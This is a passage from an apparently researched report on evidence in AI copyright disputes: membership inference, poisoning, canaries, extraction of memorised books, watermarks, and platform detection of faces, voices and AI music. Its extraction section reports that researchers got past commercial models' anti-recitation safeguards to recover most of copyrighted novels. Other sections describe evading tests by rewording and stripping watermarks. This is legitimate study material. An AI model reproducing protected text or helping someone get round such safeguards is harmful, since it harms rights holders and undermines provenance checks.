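which rounds up to 13. The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects real use 80% of the time. The fraction is the standard deviation of the pair differences divided by their average. For a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, 2.326 replaces 1.645 and the answer is about 20 pairs. A publisher with hundreds of titles could easily supply that many suspected works.

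Finding the non-members is harder. A novelist would need unpublished novels that resemble her published ones as closely as the two documents in each OLMo 2 pair resembled each other. Collecting more works reduces random noise but not the bias from a bad match, so a large, badly matched collection can produce an extremely confident wrong answer. The Harry Potter objection applies here too, because reviews and quotations expose a model to the content of published works but not unpublished ones.

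### Developers who reword their training data

The OLMo 2 researchers tested the same text they had inserted. A developer who expects a membership test could reword the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting dispute as a protocol with three parties. The prosecutor has a text, can query the model, and claims that the model trained on the text. The accused controls the training data and may reword it as long as the meaning stays the same. The judge cannot see the training data and must decide by comparing the test's score with a fixed threshold. Ertan and colleagues argue that a test is reliable enough for court only if rewording barely changes its score.

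They built a rewording system called SAGE, which keeps the meaning of a passage while reusing as little of its wording as possible. It needs no access to the internals of the model that will be trained on the result. A harsher version, SAGE-R, also removes names, numbers and dates. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's existing LLaMA-3.2-3B model on original or reworded texts from five sources. The prosecutor always tested the original wording. The ranges below cover the five sources.

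| Training text | AUC, average of eight tests | AUC, reference ratio | Caught by reference ratio at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66–0.69 | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% |
| SAGE | 0.56–0.60 | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% |
| SAGE-R | 0.52–0.55 | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% |

These results come from fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the model's weights, the tests kept an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 despite the rewording. Ertan and colleagues reply that rewording still shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unstable.

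They also argue that the model kept what it had learned. Language models acting as judges gave the SAGE models' answers an average score of 52.8, compared with 49.5 for answers from models trained on the originals. This is weak support, because training on the originals had raised the scores by only 1.3 to 6.5 points, depending on the source. The scores are therefore too insensitive to measure precisely how much knowledge survives rewording.

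The prosecutor in this experiment also used less sophisticated methods than the accused. A real prosecutor could test many rewordings of the disputed text and combine the results, which Ertan and colleagues leave to future work. Rewording may also leave its own evidence, because a developer has to copy the originals to reword them, and a court could ask for the records.

A difference in format can also weaken the trace. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as text derived from their LaTeX source, then tested the text of the PDF versions. The effect was about a third as large as with the LaTeX text, although the estimate is imprecise. A rights holder who tests a different version of a work from the one used in training could therefore miss real use, even if the developer did nothing to evade detection.

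A developer can also dispute a correct result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that a model owner with the full training records can construct a training log that omits the disputed item but still produces the same model within a small error. The method produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the items in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a set of small photographs. Such a log shows that the developer could have trained the model without the item, which may be enough to raise doubt. The method failed for unusual items, and the experiments used only small image classifiers. A court that obtained the original records could check the log against them.

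### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can mislead a membership inference test by poisoning, which means planting altered material in data that the developer will use. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (*What Really is a Member?*, 2025) give the example of a disgruntled author who plants text online so that a model appears to have trained on novels that its developer carefully excluded. Someone could also make a model appear not to have trained on a work that it did train on.

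The researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 100,000 background texts and 500 test texts. The poisoner had a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and could replace texts in the training data. It took one replacement to hide a member and ten to make a non-member look like a member. The replacements did not change whether a text counted as a member under the definition in use. Under one definition, a text is a member if the training data contains any text that shares seven consecutive tokens with it. With that definition, poisoning lowered the AUC of the best test from 0.647 to 0.089, so the test ranked most non-members above most members.

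Part of this result depends on how membership is defined. A planted text can avoid sharing seven consecutive tokens with a novel and still be close enough for a court to call it a copy, and then flagging the novel would be correct. But the AUC also fell, from 0.632 to 0.281, under a definition based on similarity of meaning, which weakens that objection.

Testing many works together did not stop poisoning from reversing the results. In a collection-level test, the p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if the model had not trained on the collection, so a low value is evidence that it did. Under the seven-token definition, poisoning raised the p-value for real members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001.

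Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that accuracy on clean data has a cost. If A is how far a test beats guessing on clean data and A′ is how far it beats guessing on poisoned data, then

A + A′ ≤ δ,

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts reproduce the effect of the texts they imitate. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and a test that beats guessing by some margin on clean data must fall below guessing by at least the same margin on poisoned data. Making the test more sensitive only gives the poisoner a stronger effect to exploit.

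The experiments covered only fine-tuning. In the first, much longer stage of training, a poisoner would have to get planted texts into a far larger collection without controlling which texts the developer keeps. Mangaokar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a poisoner could do this, but they did not test whether the planted texts would mislead a membership test.

### Images

Regeneration, the process that makes a picture's source hard to find, can also help test whether a model was trained on that picture. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) ask an image generator to redraw a picture several times, with increasing freedom to depart from it. The redrawn versions tend to be closer to the original if the picture was in the training data. The test needs only the service's ordinary interface and a caption.

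Bohacek and Farid fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 street photographs, and their test identified 74% of them as training images at a 1% false-positive rate. It also identified 90% of 74 pictures that an older version of Stable Diffusion was known to reproduce almost exactly. Ten pictures that Midjourney appears to have memorised showed the same pattern.

These figures are far better than the results for text, but the cases were much easier. A picture in a fine-tuning set of 100 has more influence on a model than one among billions, and memorised pictures are the easiest members to detect. In the test on memorised pictures, the non-members were AI-generated, so the test may partly have separated ordinary pictures from generated ones. Each round of the street-photograph test included only about 40 non-members, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate well.

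Łapacz and colleagues address the shortage of non-members, which limits every collection-level test. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, create non-members by having a different type of generator redraw the suspected pictures. They also pass the suspected pictures through part of that generator, so that both groups carry similar traces of the software. If a model trained on a share π of the suspected pictures, their scores s should follow

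p(s) = π × p(s | member) + (1 − π) × p(s | non-member).

The redrawn pictures provide an estimate of the non-member scores, which software uses to estimate π. The whole process took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor for 1,000 pictures, compared with more than 1,500 hours to train a single comparison model.

With 1,000 pictures, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points for four models that generate a picture piece by piece. For a diffusion model, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, it was 22 to 28 points. The tests did not include a model trained on none of the pictures, which is the case that matters most to an innocent developer. With an average error of around ten points, the method could not reliably distinguish such a developer from one who had used a tenth of the collection. The objection of Zhang and colleagues also still applies, because redrawn pictures are another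 substitute for a retrained model.

### Music

Single recordings are as hard to identify as single documents. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) tested four models that generate music or other sound. They also measured how many samples a test of a whole collection needed to keep false alarms to 1%, given an equal number of comparable samples that the model was not trained on.

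| Model | Training data | Best AUC for one item | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | 20 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 files | 0.517 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | 300 |
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.553 | 900 |

TANGO had the smallest training set and was by far the easiest to test. Testing the other three models took more samples than most individual artists have, although a record company could supply enough. A musician could cut each song into short clips, but clips from the same song resemble each other and would provide less evidence than the same number of separate songs. The musician would also need unreleased recordings in the same style to use as non-members for comparison.

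In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025) did no better than chance at identifying the training examples of MuseGAN, an older music generator, even with access to its internals. They then overtrained a second copy on a tenth of the data, which should have made its training examples easier to identify. The test found 11% of them on average, when guessing would have found about 10%.

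### What courts have used instead

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court held that training on books did not infringe copyright, though claims about pirated copies were separate. According to Ertan and colleagues, the decision relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. A membership test is unnecessary once a company admits that it trained on a book. Where a company admits less, a court can order it to disclose its data, as in the agreement that requires Midjourney to hand over the images and video used to train several of its models. Searching those files can show directly whether they include a registered picture.

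Membership tests could still help before disclosure. Rezaei and Liu suggest using them to guide an investigation and confirming the result with other evidence. A publisher might test its whole catalogue, ask first about the titles with the highest scores, and then look for those titles in the developer's records. A false alarm at that stage would waste some of the investigators' time but would not decide the case. If the developer no longer has the records, the publisher would have only a high score, with no known error rate to give the judge.

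## Watermarks, canaries and extraction: evidence that can be planted or recovered

A membership score has no known error rate because nobody can observe how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed work. A rights holder can get around this by planting something random in the work before publishing it, so that the odds of a chance match depend on the random draw rather than on the model. They can also recover a passage from the model that is too long to be a coincidence. AI companies plant marks in their models' outputs, but these help identify AI-generated content, not what a model was trained on.

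### Why a random draw gives a known error rate

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and form, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of an article's web page, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. The newspaper never publishes the other 999. Later it measures a model's loss on all 1,000 strings and finds that the published one has the lowest loss.

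If the model never trained on the page, the chance of this result is 1 in 1,000, whatever the model is like. Every model has some string that it predicts best. Without training on the page, that string has no connection to the draw, and the draw had one chance in 1,000 of picking it. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. If the owner draws a canary uniformly from a set X and counts it as a match when it ranks among the first k,

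false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|.

Accepting any place in the top ten would therefore raise the rate to 1%. The newspaper doesn't need to retrain anything, because the probability is over possible draws rather than possible models.

A match like this can be much stronger evidence than a membership score. Even if the canary ranked first only 30% of the time after training on the page, that result would be 300 times as likely with training as without it. A judge who initially saw a 10% chance that the page was used in training would raise that estimate to 97%, compared with 30% after the best single-document flag in the basic OLMo 2 test.

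The proof holds only if the draw is random and publishing the canary changes nothing else in the training data. Harry Potter's name would fail the second condition because thousands of other pages repeat it. A meaningless string that readers never see is unlikely to inspire other writing, but a site that automatically copies whole pages could copy the string. In that case, a match shows that the model trained on the string, but not where the developer found it. A dishonest owner could also deliberately post the string elsewhere.

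The newspaper also needs proof of which string it drew. Otherwise it could test the model first and then claim that the winning string was the canary. Depositing a sealed, dated record with a third party before publication would prevent this. The newspaper should also say how many models it tested, since testing 100 models that weren't trained on the canary would give about a 10% chance of at least one false match.

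*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses the same ranking with invisible marks in text. It also requires the tester to score the unused marks in the same surrounding text as the published mark, because context affects a model's predictions. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) instead uses a t-test to compare the average log-probability of many planted canaries with that of control strings. The test's error rate depends on how well the controls match the canaries.

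### Copyright traps and repetition

Mapmakers used to invent streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. The researchers put one computer-written trap sentence into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it between 1 and 1,000 times. They chose a small model because it memorises little. On books without traps, two existing tests of whether a text was in the training data had AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524, where 0.5 is chance.

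The table gives the AUC of a test for distinguishing the planted traps from similar unused ones by comparing the model's loss with a reference model's.

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated a great many times worked, and training went through the data twice. Unusual wording also helped. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

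A thousand copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average length of the books in the experiment. No novelist would accept so much added text, but an online publisher could spread the copies over many pages and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web crawler picks up text hidden this way.

An AUC of 0.748 is too low to rely on one trap, but an owner can plant several. If each planted trap is paired with a matching trap that is never planted, the planted one should score higher in about 75% of pairs if the model trained on it and 50% if it did not. To detect that difference 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, the owner needs roughly 23 independent traps with 1,000 copies of each, or roughly 78 with 100 copies of each.

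### Deduplication

Developers routinely remove repeated text from training data because this makes training cheaper and often improves the model. Removing duplicate documents does not remove traps, since the documents containing them differ. But some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears elsewhere in the data, which would remove a 100-token trap repeated word for word. Meeus and colleagues still consider traps useful because removing repeated runs is expensive for large collections.

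Deduplication is also imperfect. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences repeated fewer than 35 times. It did not help with sequences repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because it missed near-duplicates.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, designed traps to avoid that weakness. Each copy differs from the original trap in a few words, spaced so that no two copies share a run of 50 tokens. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each with ten copies of a 100-token trap. Identical copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and copies with four tokens replaced gave 0.87. Even with 32 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.68, against 0.59 for a single copy, so the model was combining what the variants had in common.

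Ten copies were enough here only because the researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of books. Varied traps also don't help against a developer who rewords everything before training, as in the SAGE experiments, or who keeps only the text a reader would see.

### Marked training text

An owner can instead spread the mark through the whole text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, and a language model rewrites the text with a slight preference for green tokens. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, unmarked text would contain about 9 green tokens and the marked version contains 28. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 14 trillion.

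A model trained on marked text learns a weaker form of the same preference for green tokens, so the owner can test its predictions or outputs for an excess of them. The test's error rate is again known because the key was random. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the signal with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was marked. Fernandez also reports detecting it in models fine-tuned on marked text.

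*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) checks for false alarms more directly. For each model trained on marked text, the researchers trained a twin on the unmarked version and ran the same test on both, a comparison that outsiders normally lack. Their larger experiments used 10 billion training tokens and varied when the marked text appeared and whether training started from scratch or from an existing model.

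This kind of marking may suit product descriptions or technical manuals, but a poet would probably not let software choose the words. Canaries and marked text, like hardening and active indexing, cannot protect a work already in circulation.

### Extraction as proof

Extraction doesn't require planting anything in the training data beforehand. If a model produces a long passage of a book from a prompt that doesn't contain it, the passage must have been in the training data in some form. The probability of producing a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if a model gave every correct token a 50% chance, which is high for unfamiliar prose, it would produce a given 50-token passage only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

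*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a 25-token prompt, reproduced a 275-token passage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* verbatim 36% of the time. That requires an average probability of more than 99.6% per token.

Researchers usually require the output to match at least 50 tokens of the source text, or about 37 words. The passage should also be distinctive, and the prompt must not reveal it, because a chatbot that repeats a novel's first line from the prompt has only copied the prompt. These rules make a false accusation very unlikely, but they don't give an exact error rate as a canary does, because nobody can list all the passages the model might plausibly have written instead.

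A short extracted passage may also come from a source other than the book. When continuing a famous line from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model once added the author's name after the quotation, as a web page of quotations might. A match that runs for thousands of words is much harder to explain this way.

### Books recovered from open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can read its token probabilities directly. Cooper and colleagues took 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. The table shows, for two books, the share of the text in passages above each probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard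 Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
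| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that researchers generated nearly the whole book from its first line. A word-by-word comparison with the original gave a similarity of 0.992, and most differences were in spacing, capital letters and spelling. The model had also memorised almost all of Orwell's *1984*, but the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

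Extraction can prove that a model was trained on a work, but a failed extraction is almost no evidence that it wasn't, so it gives developers a weak defence. Pythia was trained on a dataset that includes *Harry Potter*, yet extraction recovered less than half a percent of the book.

### Books recovered from commercial models

Commercial services hide the token probabilities and try to stop their models from reciting protected text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these services in August and September 2025 and found that some of the safeguards failed. The researchers supplied only a short opening from each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

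| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between services, so the table isn't a ranking of the companies. All four have released newer models since. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and recovered nothing.

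Evidence of this kind could affect the outcome of a lawsuit. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in the first two US rulings on language models and fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. Each author needs a result for her own book and the model she is suing over, because an average extraction rate from a research paper won't help her if that model has memorized little of her book.

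### The dispute over five-word matches

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning can make models reproduce far more memorised text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then tested them on others by having them write passages from plot summaries. The study used 81 books. By the paper's measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

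*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that this measure is invalid. Cooper published the criticism after people considering lawsuits asked about using the figures. The measure counts any match of five consecutive words, anywhere in the book, and pools 100 outputs for every excerpt, so a book of 300 excerpts is compared with 30,000 outputs. An ordinary five-word phrase with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any one output would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000.

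The summaries are also a problem because GPT-4o wrote them from the excerpts that the models had to reproduce. The researchers removed matches that repeated five or more words of the prompt, but a detailed summary can steer a model towards the original wording without containing it. Cooper objects that they did not run the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have let them measure both effects.

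Cooper co-authored both book-extraction studies above, which use stricter measures, and so has a stake in the dispute, but the arithmetic supports the criticism. Cooper also accepts that some of the paper's outputs matched a book for hundreds of words in a row, which chance cannot explain. A plaintiff could safely cite those passages, but not the 85–90% figure.

### Marks that AI companies add

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for generated material. According to *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026), Google uses the text version in Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude. C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a cryptographically signed record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how people edited it.

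| Mark | Who adds it | What a match supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary or marked text | Rights holder | A model trained on the marked text | Whether its outputs copy the work |
| Watermark in a published picture | Rights holder | The file derives from the marked copy | Whether the use was lawful |
| SynthID | AI company | The company's model produced the item | Whether the item copies anyone's work |
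| C2PA metadata | Whoever signs the file, such as a camera maker or AI company | The signer vouched for this file and its record | Whether the record is true |

A missing mark proves little. Taking a screenshot discards C2PA metadata, and many generators add no watermark at all.

Text watermarks may also be weakest in the outputs that most clearly infringe copyright. A distortion-free watermark, which doesn't change the overall distribution of a model's outputs, works by steering random choices between possible continuations. Yossef and colleagues note that if a prompt has only one possible output, there is nothing to steer. A model reciting a memorised chapter comes close to that case.

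Someone without access to a model's internals can still mark its outputs by generating several candidates and using a secret key to choose one. Yossef and colleagues prove a limit on this method. With N candidates,

true-positive rate ≤ N × false-positive rate.

With 32 candidates and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector can catch at most 32% of marked images, and a match raises the odds that an image is marked by a factor of at most 32. Several outputs from one source give much stronger evidence. In tests with 32 candidates, the AUC was 0.920 for one image and 1.000 for ten. The method is therefore better suited to checking a social media account than to settling a dispute over a single picture.

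### Watermarks under generative editing

In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested whether image watermarks survive when someone asks an AI editor to change the picture. They combined eight watermarking methods with five editors and five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style, and set the detection thresholds to give a false-positive rate of about 1%. All eight methods hide their signal in the random noise from which a diffusion model builds a picture. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise.

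Tree-Ring, an early method that puts a pattern of rings into the noise, survived in 63% to 80% of edited images, depending on the editor. The other seven methods survived in at least 98.6%. The differences between methods were clearer after further changes such as blurring and compression.

| Method | Detected after editing | Detected after editing and one further distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
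| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark, Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99–100% |

Lee and Cho developed HSTR and HSQR themselves, but methods from other groups did equally well or better.

Editing weakens even the watermarks that are still detected every time. Lee and Cho also measured how many standard deviations separate the scores of marked and unmarked images. After one edit, the six methods for which this measure was informative kept only 56% to 70% of their original separation. Suppose two methods both keep 60% and scores are normally distributed. If the first starts with a separation of 10 standard deviations, it still has 6, and a 1% threshold catches practically every marked image. If the second starts with 4, it has 2.4 left, and the same threshold catches only about half. The stronger methods remained detectable because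 they started with much more separation than they needed. After five edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five methods remained at 100%.

A watermark that survives one kind of change may not survive another. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) tested watermarks added to finished pictures. Robust-Wide, which its designers trained to withstand AI editing, kept 95% to 99% of its hidden message through such edits. After a mirror flip, it recovered 45% of the bits, no better than guessing. TrustMark recovered 99.9% of its message after a flip but only 86% to 90% after three of the four kinds of AI edit.

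### Removing or replacing a mark on purpose

*Attention to Neural Plagiarism* (Zou, Gong and Wang, 2026) describes an evader who is trying to remove the watermark, which none of the editors in Lee and Cho's test were doing. The evader has the marked picture and a public diffusion model but doesn't know the mark. Software searches for a new version that looks much the same to people but whose internal representation differs enough from the original's to disrupt the watermark. Zou and colleagues report that diffusion models can replicate protected images this way, including ones with advanced invisible watermarks.

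This is consistent with the high survival rates under editing. An ordinary editor changes only what the prompt requires, and most of the hidden signal happens to remain. An adaptive evader keeps searching until the signal is disturbed, while changing the visible picture as little as possible. The 100% scores therefore apply only to people who restyle a picture without thinking about watermarks.

Zou and colleagues describe a second aim, which they call an ambiguity attack. The evader removes the owner's mark and adds a rival one, so two nearly identical pictures carry valid marks that name different owners. A better detector would not help, because it would read both marks correctly. A dated original could settle the dispute, but Zou and colleagues note that people often have no record of when they created a work.

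## How platforms enforce rights automatically, and how false claims get through

A platform has to decide quickly what to do with an upload, usually with only a software match or a complaint as evidence. It rarely sees a dated original or a sealed record of who planted which mark. Since 2025, YouTube and Meta have nevertheless extended automatic enforcement from registered recordings to faces, singing voices and comedians' videos. Several music services have also begun to treat tracks differently if software classifies them as AI-made.

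### Searching for a face

YouTube's likeness detection looks for videos in which AI has generated or altered the face of someone who has enrolled. According to YouTube's help page, applicants must be adults and submit a government identity document and a short selfie video, and verification can take up to five days. YouTube uses the selfie video to help confirm the applicant's identity and, together with images from the applicant's own uploads, as the reference for later matching.

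The software scans each new video once. It detects every face, including those of bystanders and children, and immediately discards the data for any that don't match an enrolled person. PPC Land notes that it does not search videos uploaded before the person enrolled.

The enrolled person watches each matched video and can ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules, file a copyright removal request if it uses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. YouTube's staff decide on privacy requests and consider whether the video is parody or satire. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* says that "detection does not guarantee removal" and that the company protects satire of world leaders. Rijo's article on likeness claims describes four categories under which uploaders can dispute a claim that blocks their video.

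The enrolled person's review matters because a face match cannot show that a video is fake. A good deepfake is designed to resemble the real face, so fake and genuine footage both score highly. YouTube says the tool may list real clips of the person, which they can't have removed under its privacy rules. Unlike a YouTube reviewer, the person usually knows whether they ever filmed the scene.

Sending matches to the people concerned also spreads out the work of reviewing them. If 3 million people enrolled, new uploads contained 20 million faces a day, and the software wrongly matched one in 100 million pairs of unrelated faces, it would produce 600,000 false alerts a day. Each person would receive only about one every five days. YouTube calls the tool experimental, and its help page gives no error rate.

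### From faces to voices

YouTube launched its likeness detection tool in 2025 for members of its Partner Program, which lets creators earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. In April it added celebrities and their agencies, who don't need a YouTube channel to use the tool, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May, YouTube began opening the tool to all creators aged 18 or over.

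YouTube's likeness detection matched only faces until the autumn. Reports from September disagree about what changed. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice as an additional layer to make matches more accurate, while Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, wrote that voice would come later. If voice only helps to confirm a face match, the system would not find a recording that imitates someone's voice without showing their face.

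On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool for singing voices. It scans the site for AI-generated imitations of participating artists, who can request removal or leave a match up (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The tool is for singers who opt in, so a podcaster whose speaking voice someone has cloned may still have to find the recording and file a privacy complaint.

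The singing tool has to determine both that a voice sounds like the artist's and that AI produced it. A tribute singer could meet the first condition without any software. Artists cannot yet earn money from the matches (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). An uploader usually loses only some advertising income to a mistaken Content ID claim, but loses the whole video if a mistaken voice match leads to removal.

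### The NO FAKES Act

YouTube's own rules matter a great deal because US copyright law does not protect a voice. The owner of a recording cannot use copyright to stop someone from making a new recording that merely sounds like it. State laws give some protection against commercial use of a person's identity, but they vary.

The NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supports, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026).

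The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the committee not to advance the bill in that form. Writing for the group, Mullin (2026) argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The worry is reasonable because, under copyright's notice and takedown system, a platform risks more by ignoring a valid notice than by obeying a bad one. Better detection would not protect satire, since a satirist's imitation of a politician is meant to be recognisable and a better detector would find it more reliably.

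On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass the bill in the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill was not voted down and can still pass, but its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Detecting AI-made music

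A fingerprint shows whether an upload contains a particular registered recording, so it cannot identify a newly generated song that nobody has registered. A detector of AI-made music is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine-made audio. It has no reference recording to compare the song with, so it looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, whatever the tune.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Afchar and colleagues at the streaming service Deezer, explains one such trace. It shows that many generators leave small peaks at regular intervals in the frequency spectrum because they build sound by repeatedly expanding a short series of numbers into a longer one. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's design.

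This also explains why simple changes can confuse a detector. Playing a recording faster by a factor r moves a peak at frequency f to

f′ = r × f.

Raising the pitch by one semitone this way makes r about 1.059, so a peak at 5,000 hertz moves to about 5,297. A detector trained to check 5,000 hertz will no longer find the peak there. Re-encoding can remove the peaks altogether, because compression discards faint details.

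An earlier paper from the same group, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, measured the effect. The researchers took real recordings and passed copies through the part of a music generator that compresses and rebuilds sound. Both sets contained the same music, so a classifier could not tell them apart by genre or instrument. It reached 99.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply after some changes to pitch, speed or encoding, which require no knowledge of the detector. The classifier also struggled with generators missing from its training data. Training on altered examples helps against alterations the developers anticipated, but it cannot supply examples from unreleased generators.

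Deezer began tagging fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 and excluding them from its automatic recommendations. In January 2026 it said it was receiving about 60,000 of them a day, or 39% of all new tracks. It also judged that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, mostly because bots played them to collect royalties. Detecting fraudulent streams requires analysing listening patterns rather than sound, and fraudsters can also use bots to play human-made music.

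*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Deezer contrasts this with the 74% of music streamers in its survey who thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups, so they do not show how many listeners were mistaken.

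The 57% is also very sensitive to false positives, because one wrongly flagged track is enough to count a subscriber. If a person has 500 human-made tracks and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of such tracks, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would be about 5%. The playlist figure therefore means little without knowing the detector's error rate on ordinary music.

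Detection errors will matter more as services penalize tracks labeled AI-generated. YouTube is excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts, though they can still earn advertising revenue. Flynn reports that Tidal will ban them from 9 December 2026, while Spotify labels AI-generated artists and restricts recommendations. If a detector wrongly flags a musician's track, she has no reference recording to dispute. She would have to show how she made the track, perhaps with session files, which someone who records straight to a phone may not have.

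### Meta's tool for comedians

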